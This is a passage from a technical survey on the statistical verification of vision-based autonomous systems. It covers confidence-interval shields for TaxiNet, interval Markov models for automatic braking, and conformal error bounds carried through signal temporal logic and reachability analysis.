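Later work on TaxiNet uses the error rates to build a shield, a filter that blocks a controller's command if it is too risky. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each entry of the confusion matrix with a confidence interval. At every step, their shield computes a set of beliefs about the aircraft's true state that covers every matrix within the intervals. It allows a command only if, under all of these beliefs, the command is safe with probability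 at least β. If a safe command keeps the aircraft safe for one step with probability at least γ, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound holds with a chosen confidence over the data used to build the intervals.

The guaranteed probability falls quickly with the number of steps. For TaxiNet γ is 1, so with β = 0.95, the strictest setting tested, it is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 over 20 steps. In 200 simulated runs at the setting with the fewest failures, the aircraft failed in 25.5% and got stuck, with every command blocked, in another 21.5%. A simpler shield that treated the matrix entries as exact failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. TaxiNet's perception in this model is too poor for either shield to make the aircraft both safe and useful.

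Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change in which states the aircraft visits from a change in the error rates within a state. Separate rows for each state protect against the first kind of change, provided the aircraft's typical position within each class also stays the same. The intervals are meant to give some protection against the second kind, but their width depends on the number of images, not on how much the light varies. As a team collects more images, the intervals shrink and give less protection. The same objection applies to the provably conservative intervals covered in the next section.

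An earlier shield, described in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), replaces each estimate with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allows only commands that are safe for every state in the set. That probability is an average over all the calibration images, with no separate value for each row of a confusion matrix. The images came from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway. A robot under the shield's control visits different places, so the probability may no longer hold. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave this and a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

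### Modeling the images instead

Other research keeps the network in the analysis and replaces only the camera, using a second network that generates an image for any position. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train such a generator for a related system with a much smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, which takes 8 × 16 pixel images. Earlier teams verified this system with a different generator. The new generator has a few adjustable inputs that represent physical conditions, and it reproduces unseen images more accurately with 50,000 parameters than the older one did with 2.76 million.

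This kind of verification checks whether any allowed sequence of images could cause a failure. It covers both persistent and intermittent errors, so it needs no assumption about independence. It gives a yes or no for each starting region, but no probability. It also takes a lot of computing. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time to settle every case in a braking task with 32 × 32 pixel images. The result holds only for images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues measure how closely these resemble images from a simulator, but have no proof that relates them to images from a real camera.

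Neither approach covers deliberately altered images unless the modeler includes them. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulates an attacker who makes small changes to the pixels that reach a similar taxiing network. Without protection, the aircraft leaves the runway, yet the attack would not change a confusion matrix measured on ordinary images. The aircraft stays on the runway when a filter computes a set of possible true positions at each step and corrects the command if any of them would be unsafe.

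## Emergency braking with intervals in place of error rates

The confidence intervals for TaxiNet extended only a few steps ahead, because FACT had to derive a formula for the whole system before applying them. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the intervals into the model itself, so a model checker can analyse a complete braking manoeuvre. It also widens the intervals to allow for a detector whose performance varies within a single class of states. The aim is a conservative model, one whose computed probability of safety is never higher than the real one.

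The system is a car that has to brake by itself as it approaches an obstacle. At each step, a detector checks a camera image for the obstacle. If it reports the obstacle, the controller computes two quantities from the distance d and the speed v. One is the time to collision, d/v. The other is a warning index, the distance that would remain after full braking divided by the distance the car covers in a human driver's reaction time of 2 seconds. The car brakes fully if both quantities are at or below their thresholds, lightly if only one is, and not at all if neither is. If the detector reports nothing, the car does not brake at that step, even if it was braking at the previous one.

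The specification is G (d > 5 m), which means the car must always be farther than 5 m from the obstacle. A car that starts 50 m away at 20 m/s and never brakes violates it after 2.25 seconds. Every run ends in a stop or a collision, so the number of steps is limited.

### How a measured detection rate misleads

The simplest model divides the distance into bins and, for each bin, uses the share of test frames in which the detector found the obstacle. This model has two weaknesses, either of which can make an unsafe car look safe.

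Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a probability estimated from a finite number of test frames can be arbitrarily far from the true one. If the detector misses the obstacle in 1% of frames in some bin, the probability that 300 independent test frames contain no misses is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The measured miss rate is then zero, and the model does not allow the detector to fail in that bin. With 20 such bins, the probability that at least one has no measured misses is 0.63. If the car's last opportunity to brake falls in a bin with no measured misses, the computed probability of a collision is zero.

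The detection rate also varies inside each bin. In one of their experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues use a simulated detector that sees an obstacle at x metres with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{0.1(x − 35)}).

This probability is 0.62 at 30 m and 0.38 at 40 m. If the test frames are spread evenly over a bin from 30 to 40 m, the measured rate will be close to 0.50, which is too high for a car at the far end. Collecting more frames does not help, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.50. The average also depends on where in the bin the frames were taken, so a car that spends its time in a different part of the bin has a different detection rate.

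Păsăreanu and colleagues' intervals account for finite data but not for variation within a class. In 2023, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray extended their earlier work on confusion matrices by letting the matrix depend on distance, but they used measured rates without intervals, so their method accounts for neither.

### Building the interval model

Cleaveland and colleagues replace the measured rates with an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities [b, c] instead of a single number. Impossible transitions get [0, 0]. For all others, b must be above zero, because the model-checking algorithms require the set of possible transitions to be specified in advance.

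The construction starts from frames labelled with the true distance and the detector's output. The engineer sorts them into bins and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each. This is a confidence interval for a proportion, based directly on the binomial distribution. If a bin has k misses in n frames, the upper limit u on its miss rate is the value at which k or fewer misses would have only a small probability:

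Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)^{n−i} = α / (2|S|).

Here |S| is the number of bins and α is the total risk of error the engineer accepts. The lower limit comes from the same calculation for k or more misses. Each bin has an interval at confidence 1 − α/|S|, so by the union bound all the intervals are correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds an IMDP from such intervals. It notes that statisticians call them "exact" because they do not rely on the central limit theorem. They usually contain the true value more often than the stated confidence requires, whereas the Wilson interval, a common alternative, can contain it less often than stated. Scarbro and Mangal also use exact intervals in their shield.

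With no misses, the sum has a single term, (1 − u)ⁿ. For a single bin and an upper limit only, we can use all of α for that limit, so u = 1 − α^{1/n}. With 300 frames and α = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^{1/300} ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. If 20 bins share the same α, each gets 0.0025 and the limit rises to about 2%. The two-sided interval in the formula above halves each bin's share to 0.00125, which gives 2.2%. Sharing α over many bins therefore raises the limit only slightly. Spreading the frames over many bins raises it more. If the same 6,000 frames fill 200 bins instead of 20, each bin has only 30 frames, and the one-sided limit after no misses is 24%.

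The next step allows for variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, S-shaped like p(x) above, to the detections at all distances. They measure how much the curve changes across each bin and extend the bin's interval by that amount at both ends. They do this because a bin's average lies between its lowest and highest detection probabilities, so no point in the bin can differ from the average by more than the difference between those two. For the bin from 30 to 40 m, the simulated detector's curve changes by 0.245.

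The engineer then combines this perception model with a model of the car. The car model also divides distance and speed into regions and, for each detector output, lists every region the car could reach at the next step. It assigns no probabilities to these regions, because the car's exact distance and speed within its current region are unknown. In the combined IMDP, a transition after a detection gets the current bin's interval for a detection, and a transition after a miss gets the bin's interval for a miss.

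Finally, a model checker computes the lowest probability of satisfying G (d > 5 m). At each step, it uses the worst possible next region for the car and the worst detection probability in the interval. It can also compute the highest probability, so the result is a range of probabilities.

A much simpler example shows how the intervals affect the result. Suppose a car takes one frame at long range and one at short range, and stops in time if it detects the obstacle in either frame. In testing, the detector missed the obstacle in 150 of 300 long-range frames and in none of 300 short-range frames. There are 20 bins, α = 0.05, and the fitted curve changes by 0.12 across the long-range bin and by 0.01 across the short-range bin.

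| Miss rates used | Far frame | Near frame | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0 to 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Widened intervals | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0 to 0.032 | 0.023 |

An engineer who required a collision probability below 0.01 would accept this car on the measured rates and reject it on either set of intervals. (In software, the lower limits of zero would become very small positive numbers, to meet the requirement on b.)

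### What the theorem guarantees

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the labelled data,

lowest probability of φ in the IMDP ≤ probability of φ in the real system.

The formula φ can be any LTL safety property, meaning a property whose violations always occur within a finite number of steps. "Always farther than 5 m" is a safety property, but "eventually reach the door" is not, because a robot that has not arrived may still do so. If the model checker returns 0.95 with α = 0.05, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe. The conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), describes the model as conservative "with a user-specified probability" because the user chooses α.

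The first step of the proof is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every Clopper–Pearson interval contains the average detection probability in its bin. If they all do, and the fitted curve changes enough across each bin, the widened intervals contain the detection probability at every distance. The car model also includes every move the real car can make, so the real system is one of the systems the IMDP allows. The lowest probability over those systems therefore cannot exceed the real system's probability. Assume-guarantee contracts, covered later, make this division between perception and vehicle explicit for another braking system.

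The widening also removes a condition that applied to TaxiNet's confusion matrix, which a new controller could make wrong by changing the aircraft's typical position within a class. With the widened intervals, the guarantee holds wherever the car is in the bin, as long as distance is the only thing that matters.

### Tests with a known detector and with YOLO11

The first experiment used the simulated detector with the known curve p(x). The car started at 50 m and 20 m/s. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones at several bin widths and checked whether each range of safety probabilities contained the car's true probability, which they estimated by simulation. Even the model with measured rates produces a range, because the car's next region is uncertain.

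The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The detector was a version of YOLO11, a neural network for recognising objects in images. To collect perception data, the researchers drove towards the obstacle 500 times from about 210 m away at a constant 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 labelled frames. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, so its true probability of crashing is between 0.62 and 0.70 at 95% confidence, and its probability of staying safe is between 0.30 and 0.38.

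| Perception model | Simulated detector: is the true probability in the range? | YOLO11: is it in the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | Much like the next row, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals, not widened | Only for very narrow bins | Only for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the fitted logistic curve | Almost the same result as using the true curve | Not for narrow bins |
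| Clopper–Pearson intervals, widened | At every width | At every width |

The logistic curve did well in the first experiment because the simulated detector was logistic. The curve fit YOLO11 poorly because that detector is not logistic, and the curve's confidence intervals were too narrow to make up for the poor fit.

The failure of the measured rates with YOLO11 is harder to explain. The 181,000 frames give roughly 4,300 per 5 m of distance, so the random error in each rate should be below one percentage point if the frames are independent. The rate can also vary only a little within a narrow bin. More likely, the frames were not independent, or YOLO11 performs differently when the car is going 20 m/s and braking.

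A wide range can also contain the true probability without being useful. A range from 0 to 1 always contains it but gives an engineer no information. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges become quite conservative as the bins get wider, and leave narrowing them to future work. They also tried multiplying the widening by a factor between 0 and 1, and at 0.7 the range for the simulated detector still contained the true probability. This is probably because the simulated curve varies little within each bin compared with the widening. In the bin from 30 to 40 m, the two ends differ from the average of 0.50 by only 0.12, while the full widening is 0.245. The full amount is needed only if nearly all the test frames come from one end of the bin. However, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies if an engineer uses a smaller factor.

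### The fitted curve

The theorem assumes that, within each bin, the true detection probability varies no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption but do not prove it. The theorem can hold even if the curve's height is wrong, because the calculation uses only the curve's change across the bin. But a curve that gets the height of the true probabilities wrong may well get their slope wrong too.

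A logistic curve in distance either rises throughout or falls throughout, but a neural network may detect obstacles less reliably at one distance, for example where the obstacle's outline merges with a kerb behind it. Suppose the detection probability is 0.95 over most of a bin from 20 to 25 m but falls to 0.60 for 1 m in the middle. The bin's average is then 0.88. If the fitted curve changes by 0.05 across the bin and the Clopper–Pearson interval extends 0.015 below the average, the widened interval starts at about 0.815, far above the true value of 0.60 within that 1 m. More data would narrow the interval slightly but would not correct the error.

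An engineer can look for such spots by splitting each bin and comparing the detection rates of the parts. Narrow bins also make the assumption less important, as long as there are enough frames to fill them. If the detection probability could be shown never to change by more than c per metre, widening each interval by c times the bin width would make the curve unnecessary. For the simulated detector, c is 0.025, so the interval for a 5 m bin would widen by 0.125. Nobody has established such a limit for YOLO11.

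Factors other than distance can also affect detection. If a car's detector depended on the light as strongly as TaxiNet does, a curve fitted to distance alone would not show it, and each bin's interval would cover only the average over the lighting in the test data. The same applies to speed, since a car that brakes hard pitches forward and changes the camera's view, which runs at a constant 6 m/s do not reproduce. Checking whether intervals from one environment hold in another requires data from the new environment.

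### Successive frames

The method's Clopper–Pearson formula assumes that the frames in a bin are independent trials, and its IMDP assumes that each new detection is independent of earlier ones once the state is known.

In the CARLA data, each of the 500 runs contributed about 360 frames, or eight to nine per 5 m bin. If the frames from one run always agree within a bin, the bin's 4,300 frames contain only as much information as 500. For a detection rate near one half, a 95% interval should then extend 0.044 to either side, but the formula gives 0.015. Using one randomly chosen frame per run in each bin would fix this.

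Dependence between misses during braking is a bigger problem, because independent test frames do not reveal it. If the car with the simulated detector receives a frame every 2 m from 50 m down to 30 m and misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in all eleven frames is the product of the eleven miss rates, about 0.003. But if obstacles vary in how hard they are to see, and the detector first sees harder ones at shorter distances and then keeps seeing them, the miss rate at each distance can be the same while the probability of eleven misses is 0.38, over 100 times higher. Both detectors produce the same bins, fitted curve and intervals.

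The second detector would not always be worse for this car, because it would also see easy obstacles in every frame and brake without interruption, while the first would keep releasing the brakes. Which one causes more collisions depends on the thresholds and how hard the car can brake.

The IMDP does allow for some dependence, because model checking lets the detection probability take a different value from the interval at every step. Scarbro and Mangal do the same for their shield, explaining that this is more cautious than assuming one fixed but unknown set of error rates and takes less computation. The guarantee therefore holds as long as the probability of a miss, given everything so far in the run, stays inside the interval. In the example, the miss rate at 30 m is 0.38, but after ten misses in a row the probability of another is 0.89, which no interval of reasonable width around 0.38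 would contain. Checking the labels immediately after an error, as suggested for taxiing, would reveal the problem here too.

Complete braking runs avoid the problem. Cleaveland and colleagues' 500 runs give an interval of 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability of staying safe, assuming only that the runs are independent and nothing about bins, curves or successive frames. But that result holds only for one braking rule and one starting position and speed, and changing any of them would require another 500 runs. With the model, an engineer can reuse the 181,000 frames to compare many braking rules and starting speeds, then do complete runs for the design that looks best.

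## Conformal error bounds carried through signal temporal logic and reachability

The 500 complete braking runs showed only whether the car stayed safe. Conformal prediction also treats a complete run as one observation, but it bounds how far a perception system's estimates can be from the truth during the next run. The same bound works for any requirement on that run. The method suits numerical estimates, such as a position in metres, because their errors have a size.

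### A bound from ranks

Suppose a team records 99 runs of a robot whose true position it knows at every step, and describes each run by a single number, its error. The next run will have an error too, which makes 100. If the order of the runs carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 0.95 it is one of the 95 smallest. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. That recorded error is therefore a bound on the next run's error that holds with probability at least 0.95. ("At least" allows for ties, which can only help.)

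With K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the pth smallest error, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. If p is larger than K, there is no finite bound. Lindemann and colleagues derive from this a minimum of (1 − α)/α runs, which is 19 for α = 0.05. With 19 runs, the bound is the largest error recorded.

Statisticians call this condition on the order of the runs exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 runs would not change the joint distribution of their errors. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Runs that all use one camera with an unknown but constant fault are also exchangeable, even though their errors are related. Runs recorded in summer and a new run in snow generally are not. The argument needs no other assumption about the neural network or the distribution of its errors.

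This 0.95 is an average over both calibration sets and new runs. If the errors vary continuously, the share of future runs that respect the bound for a particular set of 99 calibration runs follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The share is below 0.95 for about 44% of calibration sets and below 0.90 for 2.5% of them. With more calibration runs, it tends to be closer to 0.95.

If a team instead wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will respect the bound, it has to use a larger recorded error. The second largest of the 99 is enough, by the same beta calculation. Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs about 640 runs before it produces any bound at these levels.

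### One number for a whole run

A requirement such as "always stay at least 1 m from the wall" can fail at any step, so the error bound has to hold at every step. The simplest way to get such a bound is to score each run by its largest error. If the next run's largest error is at most η, all its other errors are too. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because conformal prediction ranks only whole runs.

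The alternative is to compute a separate bound for each of T steps, allow each a failure probability of α/T, and combine them with the union bound. For a run of 90 steps and α = 0.05, each step's bound must hold with probability of about 0.9994, which takes at least 1,799 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single bound at α = 0.05. The prediction sets in Scarbro and colleagues' shield for taxiing cover one observation at a time, so extending them to a whole run in this way would require the same increase in calibration data.

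When the largest error is used, one difficult moment can determine η for the entire run. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, reduce this problem by first dividing each error by the largest error at the same step in a separate set of training runs. If those largest errors were 0.1 m at step 10 and 0.5 m at step 80, and the conformal bound on the scaled errors is 0.9, the bounds are 0.09 m at step 10 and 0.45 m at step 80. The scaling factors have to come from separate runs because factors computed from the calibration runs would fit those runs better than the new one, and the runs would no longer be exchangeable.

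### How much an error can change robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its formulas from predicates, which are conditions of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 on a real-valued state x. For "at least 1 m from the wall", μ is the distance to the wall minus 1. The robustness ρ of a formula measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Predicate μ at step t | μ(x_t) |
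| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | The smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | The larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| G φ over an interval | The smallest ρ(φ) at any step in the interval |
| F φ over an interval | The largest ρ(φ) at any step in the interval |

"Until" combines minimum and maximum in a similar way. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If a robot's distances from the wall are 2.1, 1.8 and 2.4 m, the predicate values are 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4 m, and the robustness of "always at least 1 m from the wall" is their minimum, 0.8 m.

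When the distances are estimates, we need to know how far the true robustness can be from the estimated one. Suppose two lists of numbers differ by at most d in each position, and let b_j be the smallest number in the second list. The matching number a_j in the first list is at most b_j + d, so the smallest number in the first list is also at most b_j + d. Swapping the lists gives the same limit in the other direction, and the same argument works for maxima. Changing the sign of every number does not change the size of the differences.

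An STL formula combines its predicate values using only minima, maxima and changes of sign, so none of its operators enlarges the error. If every state estimate is within η of the true state, and each predicate changes by at most L when the state changes by one unit, each predicate value is wrong by at most Lη. The same is then true of the whole formula:

true robustness ≥ estimated robustness − Lη.

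The distance to a fixed wall has L = 1, because moving 1 m changes it by at most 1 m. With an estimated margin of 0.8 m and η = 0.5 m, the true margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 m, so the run satisfies the requirement whenever the error bound holds. With an estimated margin of 0.4 m, the true margin could be as low as −0.1 m, so the run might violate the requirement. If the robot estimates a person's position as well as its own, each with an error of up to 0.5 m, the estimated distance between them can be wrong by up to 1 m, and a margin of 0.8 m is too small to guarantee that the run satisfies the requirement.

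Unlike the basic per-step bound for labels, this result does not include the length of the run. The engineer can also compensate for errors in "never" requirements by demanding an extra 0.5 m of estimated distance, which is not possible with true-or-false labels. This helps only with errors that have a size, because a person the detector misses has no estimated distance.

The probability applies to all runs together, and selecting runs afterwards can change it. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of runs both show an estimated margin above 0.5 m and violate the requirement. Nearly all runs with such a margin are therefore safe if nearly all runs show one, but if only one run in five does, as many as a quarter of those could violate the requirement.

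### Planning with the bound

A planner can use the result to choose a route whose estimated margin is at least Lη. Lindemann and colleagues give an example in which the bounded error is in perception. A robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places, one at step 5 and one at step 15, but it has only noisy sensor readings of their positions. They compute a conformal bound C from the larger of the two sensor errors in each calibration sample. The robot then plans to pass within 0.6 − C of the reported positions, so it passes within 0.6 of the true ones if the bound holds.

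They repeated the calibration 500 times with fresh data. The bound held in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, all consistent with 95%. The example is easier than a real perception problem because the noise comes from a known formula, although the planner does not use it, and because the robot has its readings before it sets off, so its route cannot affect the errors.

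Yu and colleagues had already applied the same idea to complex STL tasks, but they bound the error in predicting the positions of other agents, such as pedestrians. A neural network predicts each agent's path, and conformal prediction puts a ball around every predicted position so that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the balls contain the true positions. An optimizer then looks for control inputs that satisfy the formula for every possible position of the agents inside the balls. It uses the worst value of each predicate over the ball, which is never more pessimistic than subtracting Lη and is sometimes less pessimistic. They prove that if the optimizer finds a solution, the real run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − α.

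Predictions for distant steps are poor, so Yu and colleagues also have the system replan at every step. But a newly predicted ball may extend outside the old one and make the task look impossible halfway through. They therefore bound all predictions jointly, including those made at different times for the same step, and let the optimizer use whichever ball is least restrictive. With one agent and 20 steps, each run has 210 errors. A union bound over them would need at least 4,199 calibration runs, while bounding the largest scaled error still needs only 19. With probability at least 1 − α, the optimizer keeps finding solutions and the run satisfies the formula.

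This guarantee assumes that the system's actions don't affect how the other agents behave. That is plausible in one of the case studies, where the system heats a hall next to two rooms that other people control, but less plausible for a robot in a crowd.

### Formulas learned from data

Some researchers learn the formula from recorded runs instead of having an engineer write it, and use conformal prediction to express how reliably it classifies new runs. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn formulas that separate successful from failed runs of a simulated robot arm. The sign of a run's robustness gives its predicted class. For each new run, the conformal step returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

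They also build a smooth version of the conformal step into training. This lowered the share of misclassified test runs from 1.25% to 0.5% in a task with one block, and from 5.4% to 2.2% in a task with two blocks. The two-block task is to put block A and then block B into a basket, but the learned formula only requires block A to stay inside a certain box from step 24 to step 38. That was enough to classify most of the recorded runs, but a robot that placed block A correctly and dropped block B on the floor would also satisfy the formula. Similarly, the learned reward machine that mentioned only the office accepted runs without coffee.

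The guarantee is about the label, and a correctly labelled run may not satisfy the formula for its class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*. In their data from twelve manipulation tasks, no test run of the "rotate" task satisfied the formula learned for it, because the formula required a height slightly outside the recorded range. The classifier still recognised 71% of these runs because it compares how badly a run fits each class's formula.

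Their results also show that an average guarantee can hide poor coverage of individual classes. On a synthetic dataset with seven classes and a coverage target of 90%, a single threshold for all classes gave one class a coverage of only 46%. A separate threshold for each class raised this to 87%. However, separate thresholds leave less calibration data for each one, and on the manipulation data they increased the average label set from 1.13 to 1.25 labels.

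### Reachable sets

The transfer result needs the estimates from a run, so it can be used only to score the run, not to predict it. Before a robot sets off, its designer also has to account for how wrong estimates affect its steering. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set for each step that contains every state the system could be in.

For example, a robot following a line might correct half of its estimated offset from the line at each step. If the true offset is x and the estimate is x + v, the next offset is x − (x + v)/2 = x/2 − v/2. If the robot starts within 1 m of the line and |v| never exceeds 0.2 m, it is within 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 m after one step and 0.4 m after two, and the bound approaches 0.2 m. With errors of up to 0.5 m, the bounds are 0.75 m and 0.625 m, approaching 0.5 m. A requirement to stay within 0.7 m from the first step onwards is therefore guaranteed with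 the smaller error limit but not with the larger one.

Reachable sets also give a bound on STL robustness. An engineer can push every "not" inward to the predicates, then replace each predicate's value at step t with its lowest value in the set for that step. Taking the usual minima and maxima of these values then gives a lower bound on the robustness of every run that stays inside the sets. If this bound is positive, all those runs satisfy the formula.

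The size of the reachable sets depends heavily on the error bound, so a loose bound can make a safe system impossible to verify. Yu and colleagues' scaled errors tighten the bound by letting it vary with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) lets it vary with the state instead. Perception often fails at particular places or speeds. For example, images blur when a car moves fast, and laser beams reflect badly at certain angles. If different runs reach a difficult place at different times, a time-based bound has to be large at all of those times.

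### Two guarantees

The system in their analysis follows three equations:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, u_k = h(y_k).

Here x_k is the true state at step k, and f is a known model of how the state changes under the control input u_k. The network's output y_k is an estimate of g(x_k), for example the car's position, and differs from it by an unknown error v_k. The controller h is fixed. The equations don't include the camera or the network, and the analysis needs only a bound on v_k.

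Geng and colleagues divide the state space into M regions S₁, …, S_M and give each region its own share α_i of the allowed failure probability, with the shares adding up to α. For each calibration run that visits region S_i, they record the largest error while the run is inside it. The conformal bound η_i from these numbers satisfies

P(every error inside S_i during the run is at most η_i) ≥ 1 − α_i.

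The first guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every error in a run stays within the bound for the region where it occurs. This follows from the union bound, because the probability that at least one region's bound fails is at most α₁ + … + α_M = α.

The second guarantee is for the states themselves. A reachability tool computes sets X₁, …, X_T under the assumption that every error respects its region's bound. These sets contain every state that the system can reach under that assumption. If the true state is ever outside its set, some earlier error must have exceeded its bound, which happens with probability at most α. Therefore

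P(x_k is in X_k at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

The union bound now covers a few regions instead of many steps. If α = 0.05 is split equally among seven regions, a finite bound requires at least 139 calibration runs per region, compared with 1,799 if α is split among 90 separate steps. The bound allows any dependence among the errors within a region.

The second guarantee averages over starting positions, calibration sets and perception errors. In the first case study, a car starts at a random point in an interval 0.1 units long. The guarantee would still hold if every start in one stretch of 0.005 units led to a failure, since those starts make up only 5% of the total.

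### Searching for the regions

The division into regions affects how tight the bounds are but not whether they are valid, provided the researchers choose it without looking at the calibration runs. Geng and colleagues therefore use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds. They consider only regions with straight sides, which come from cutting the state space along its axes. A computer search then looks for the cuts and shares α_i that minimize

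Σ_i Σ_{samples in S_i} γ^t w_i η_i.

In this sum, t is the time step of a sample and w_i is the number of samples in region S_i. The sum also runs over the samples, so a region with twice as many samples counts about four times as much. The factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.9 in the first case study), so early steps count more than late ones. An early error has more time to grow and enlarges all the later reachable sets.

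The sum jumps when a cut moves past a data point, which rules out gradient-based methods, so Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with new candidates that combine the cuts and shares of two survivors, with some random changes.

Unequal shares can help when errors in one region have a long tail. Suppose two regions share α = 0.05 equally, and their bounds are 0.02 and 0.30. Reducing the first region's share to 0.01 might raise its bound only to 0.022, while increasing the second's to 0.04 might lower its bound to 0.20. In the first case study, however, unequal shares reduced the total size of the reachable sets by at most 3.5% compared with equal ones.

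The position of the cuts matters far more. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with equal shares, compared optimized regions with regions of equal size. The table shows the width of the largest reachable set at any step for a car on a track 1.8 units long.

| Number of regions | Equal-sized regions | Optimized regions |
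|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 |

A time-based bound gave 0.225, and a single bound for the whole state space was more than four times worse. Going from four to five equal-sized regions made the result much worse, presumably because the new boundaries were poorly placed. Leaving out the factor γ^t raised the best result for seven regions from 0.115 to 0.145.

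### Mountain Car

The first case study is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car first reverses up the opposite slope to gain speed. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image of 400 × 600 pixels, and a second network controls the engine. The controller receives the true speed, because a single image does not show it.

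Geng and colleagues blurred the images in all their runs, although the position network had been trained on images without blur. The blur made the network's errors vary strongly with position. It does not affect the conformal guarantee, because the calibration and test runs have the same blur.

They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing, with a target of 95%. The comparison method, by Cleaveland and others (2024), optimizes a separate weight for each time step. The table gives that method's best result and a selection of the state-based results.

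| Error bounds | Total width of the sets | Largest width | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, 2 regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| State-based, 3 regions | 6.016 | 0.202 | 100 hours | 96.1% |
| State-based, 4 regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| State-based, 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

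With seven regions, the sets are 21% smaller in total than the time-based ones, and the largest is 35% smaller. With two or three regions they are larger, so the method needs enough regions to separate the difficult stretches of track from the easy ones. The differences in coverage in the last column, about one percentage point, could be due to chance given the numbers of calibration and test runs, although Geng and colleagues also count the higher coverage as an advantage.

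The smaller sets take five times as long to compute. When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, the tool has to split it and follow each part with its own error bound. More regions mean more boundaries and more parts to follow.

The comparison measures how precisely each method predicts the car's position. To verify the requirement "eventually reach the top", an engineer would also have to check that, at some step, the whole reachable set lies beyond the goal.

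### A racing car with laser sensors

The second case study is closer to a real vehicle. It simulates a one-tenth-scale car taking a corner between walls at fixed throttle. The car measures distances with 21 laser beams, and a neural network estimates the car's distance from its planned path and its heading error. A particle filter, which tracks 2,000 possible positions at once, smooths these estimates. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined error.

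Perception errors were largest near the corner, so Geng and colleagues divided the floor plan in both directions. They again simulated 4,000 runs, this time of 50 steps each, with 1,000 runs for choosing the regions and 1,000 for the bounds. They report the total area of the reachable sets and the smallest distance between any set and a wall.

| Error bounds | Total area | Smallest distance to a wall | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
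|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 16.6 cm | 226 hours | 97.1% |
| State-based, 8 regions | 2.469 m² | 21.1 cm | 211 hours | 97.4% |
| State-based, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| Time-based, smallest area | 2.469 m² | 19.8 cm | 196 hours | 94.6% |
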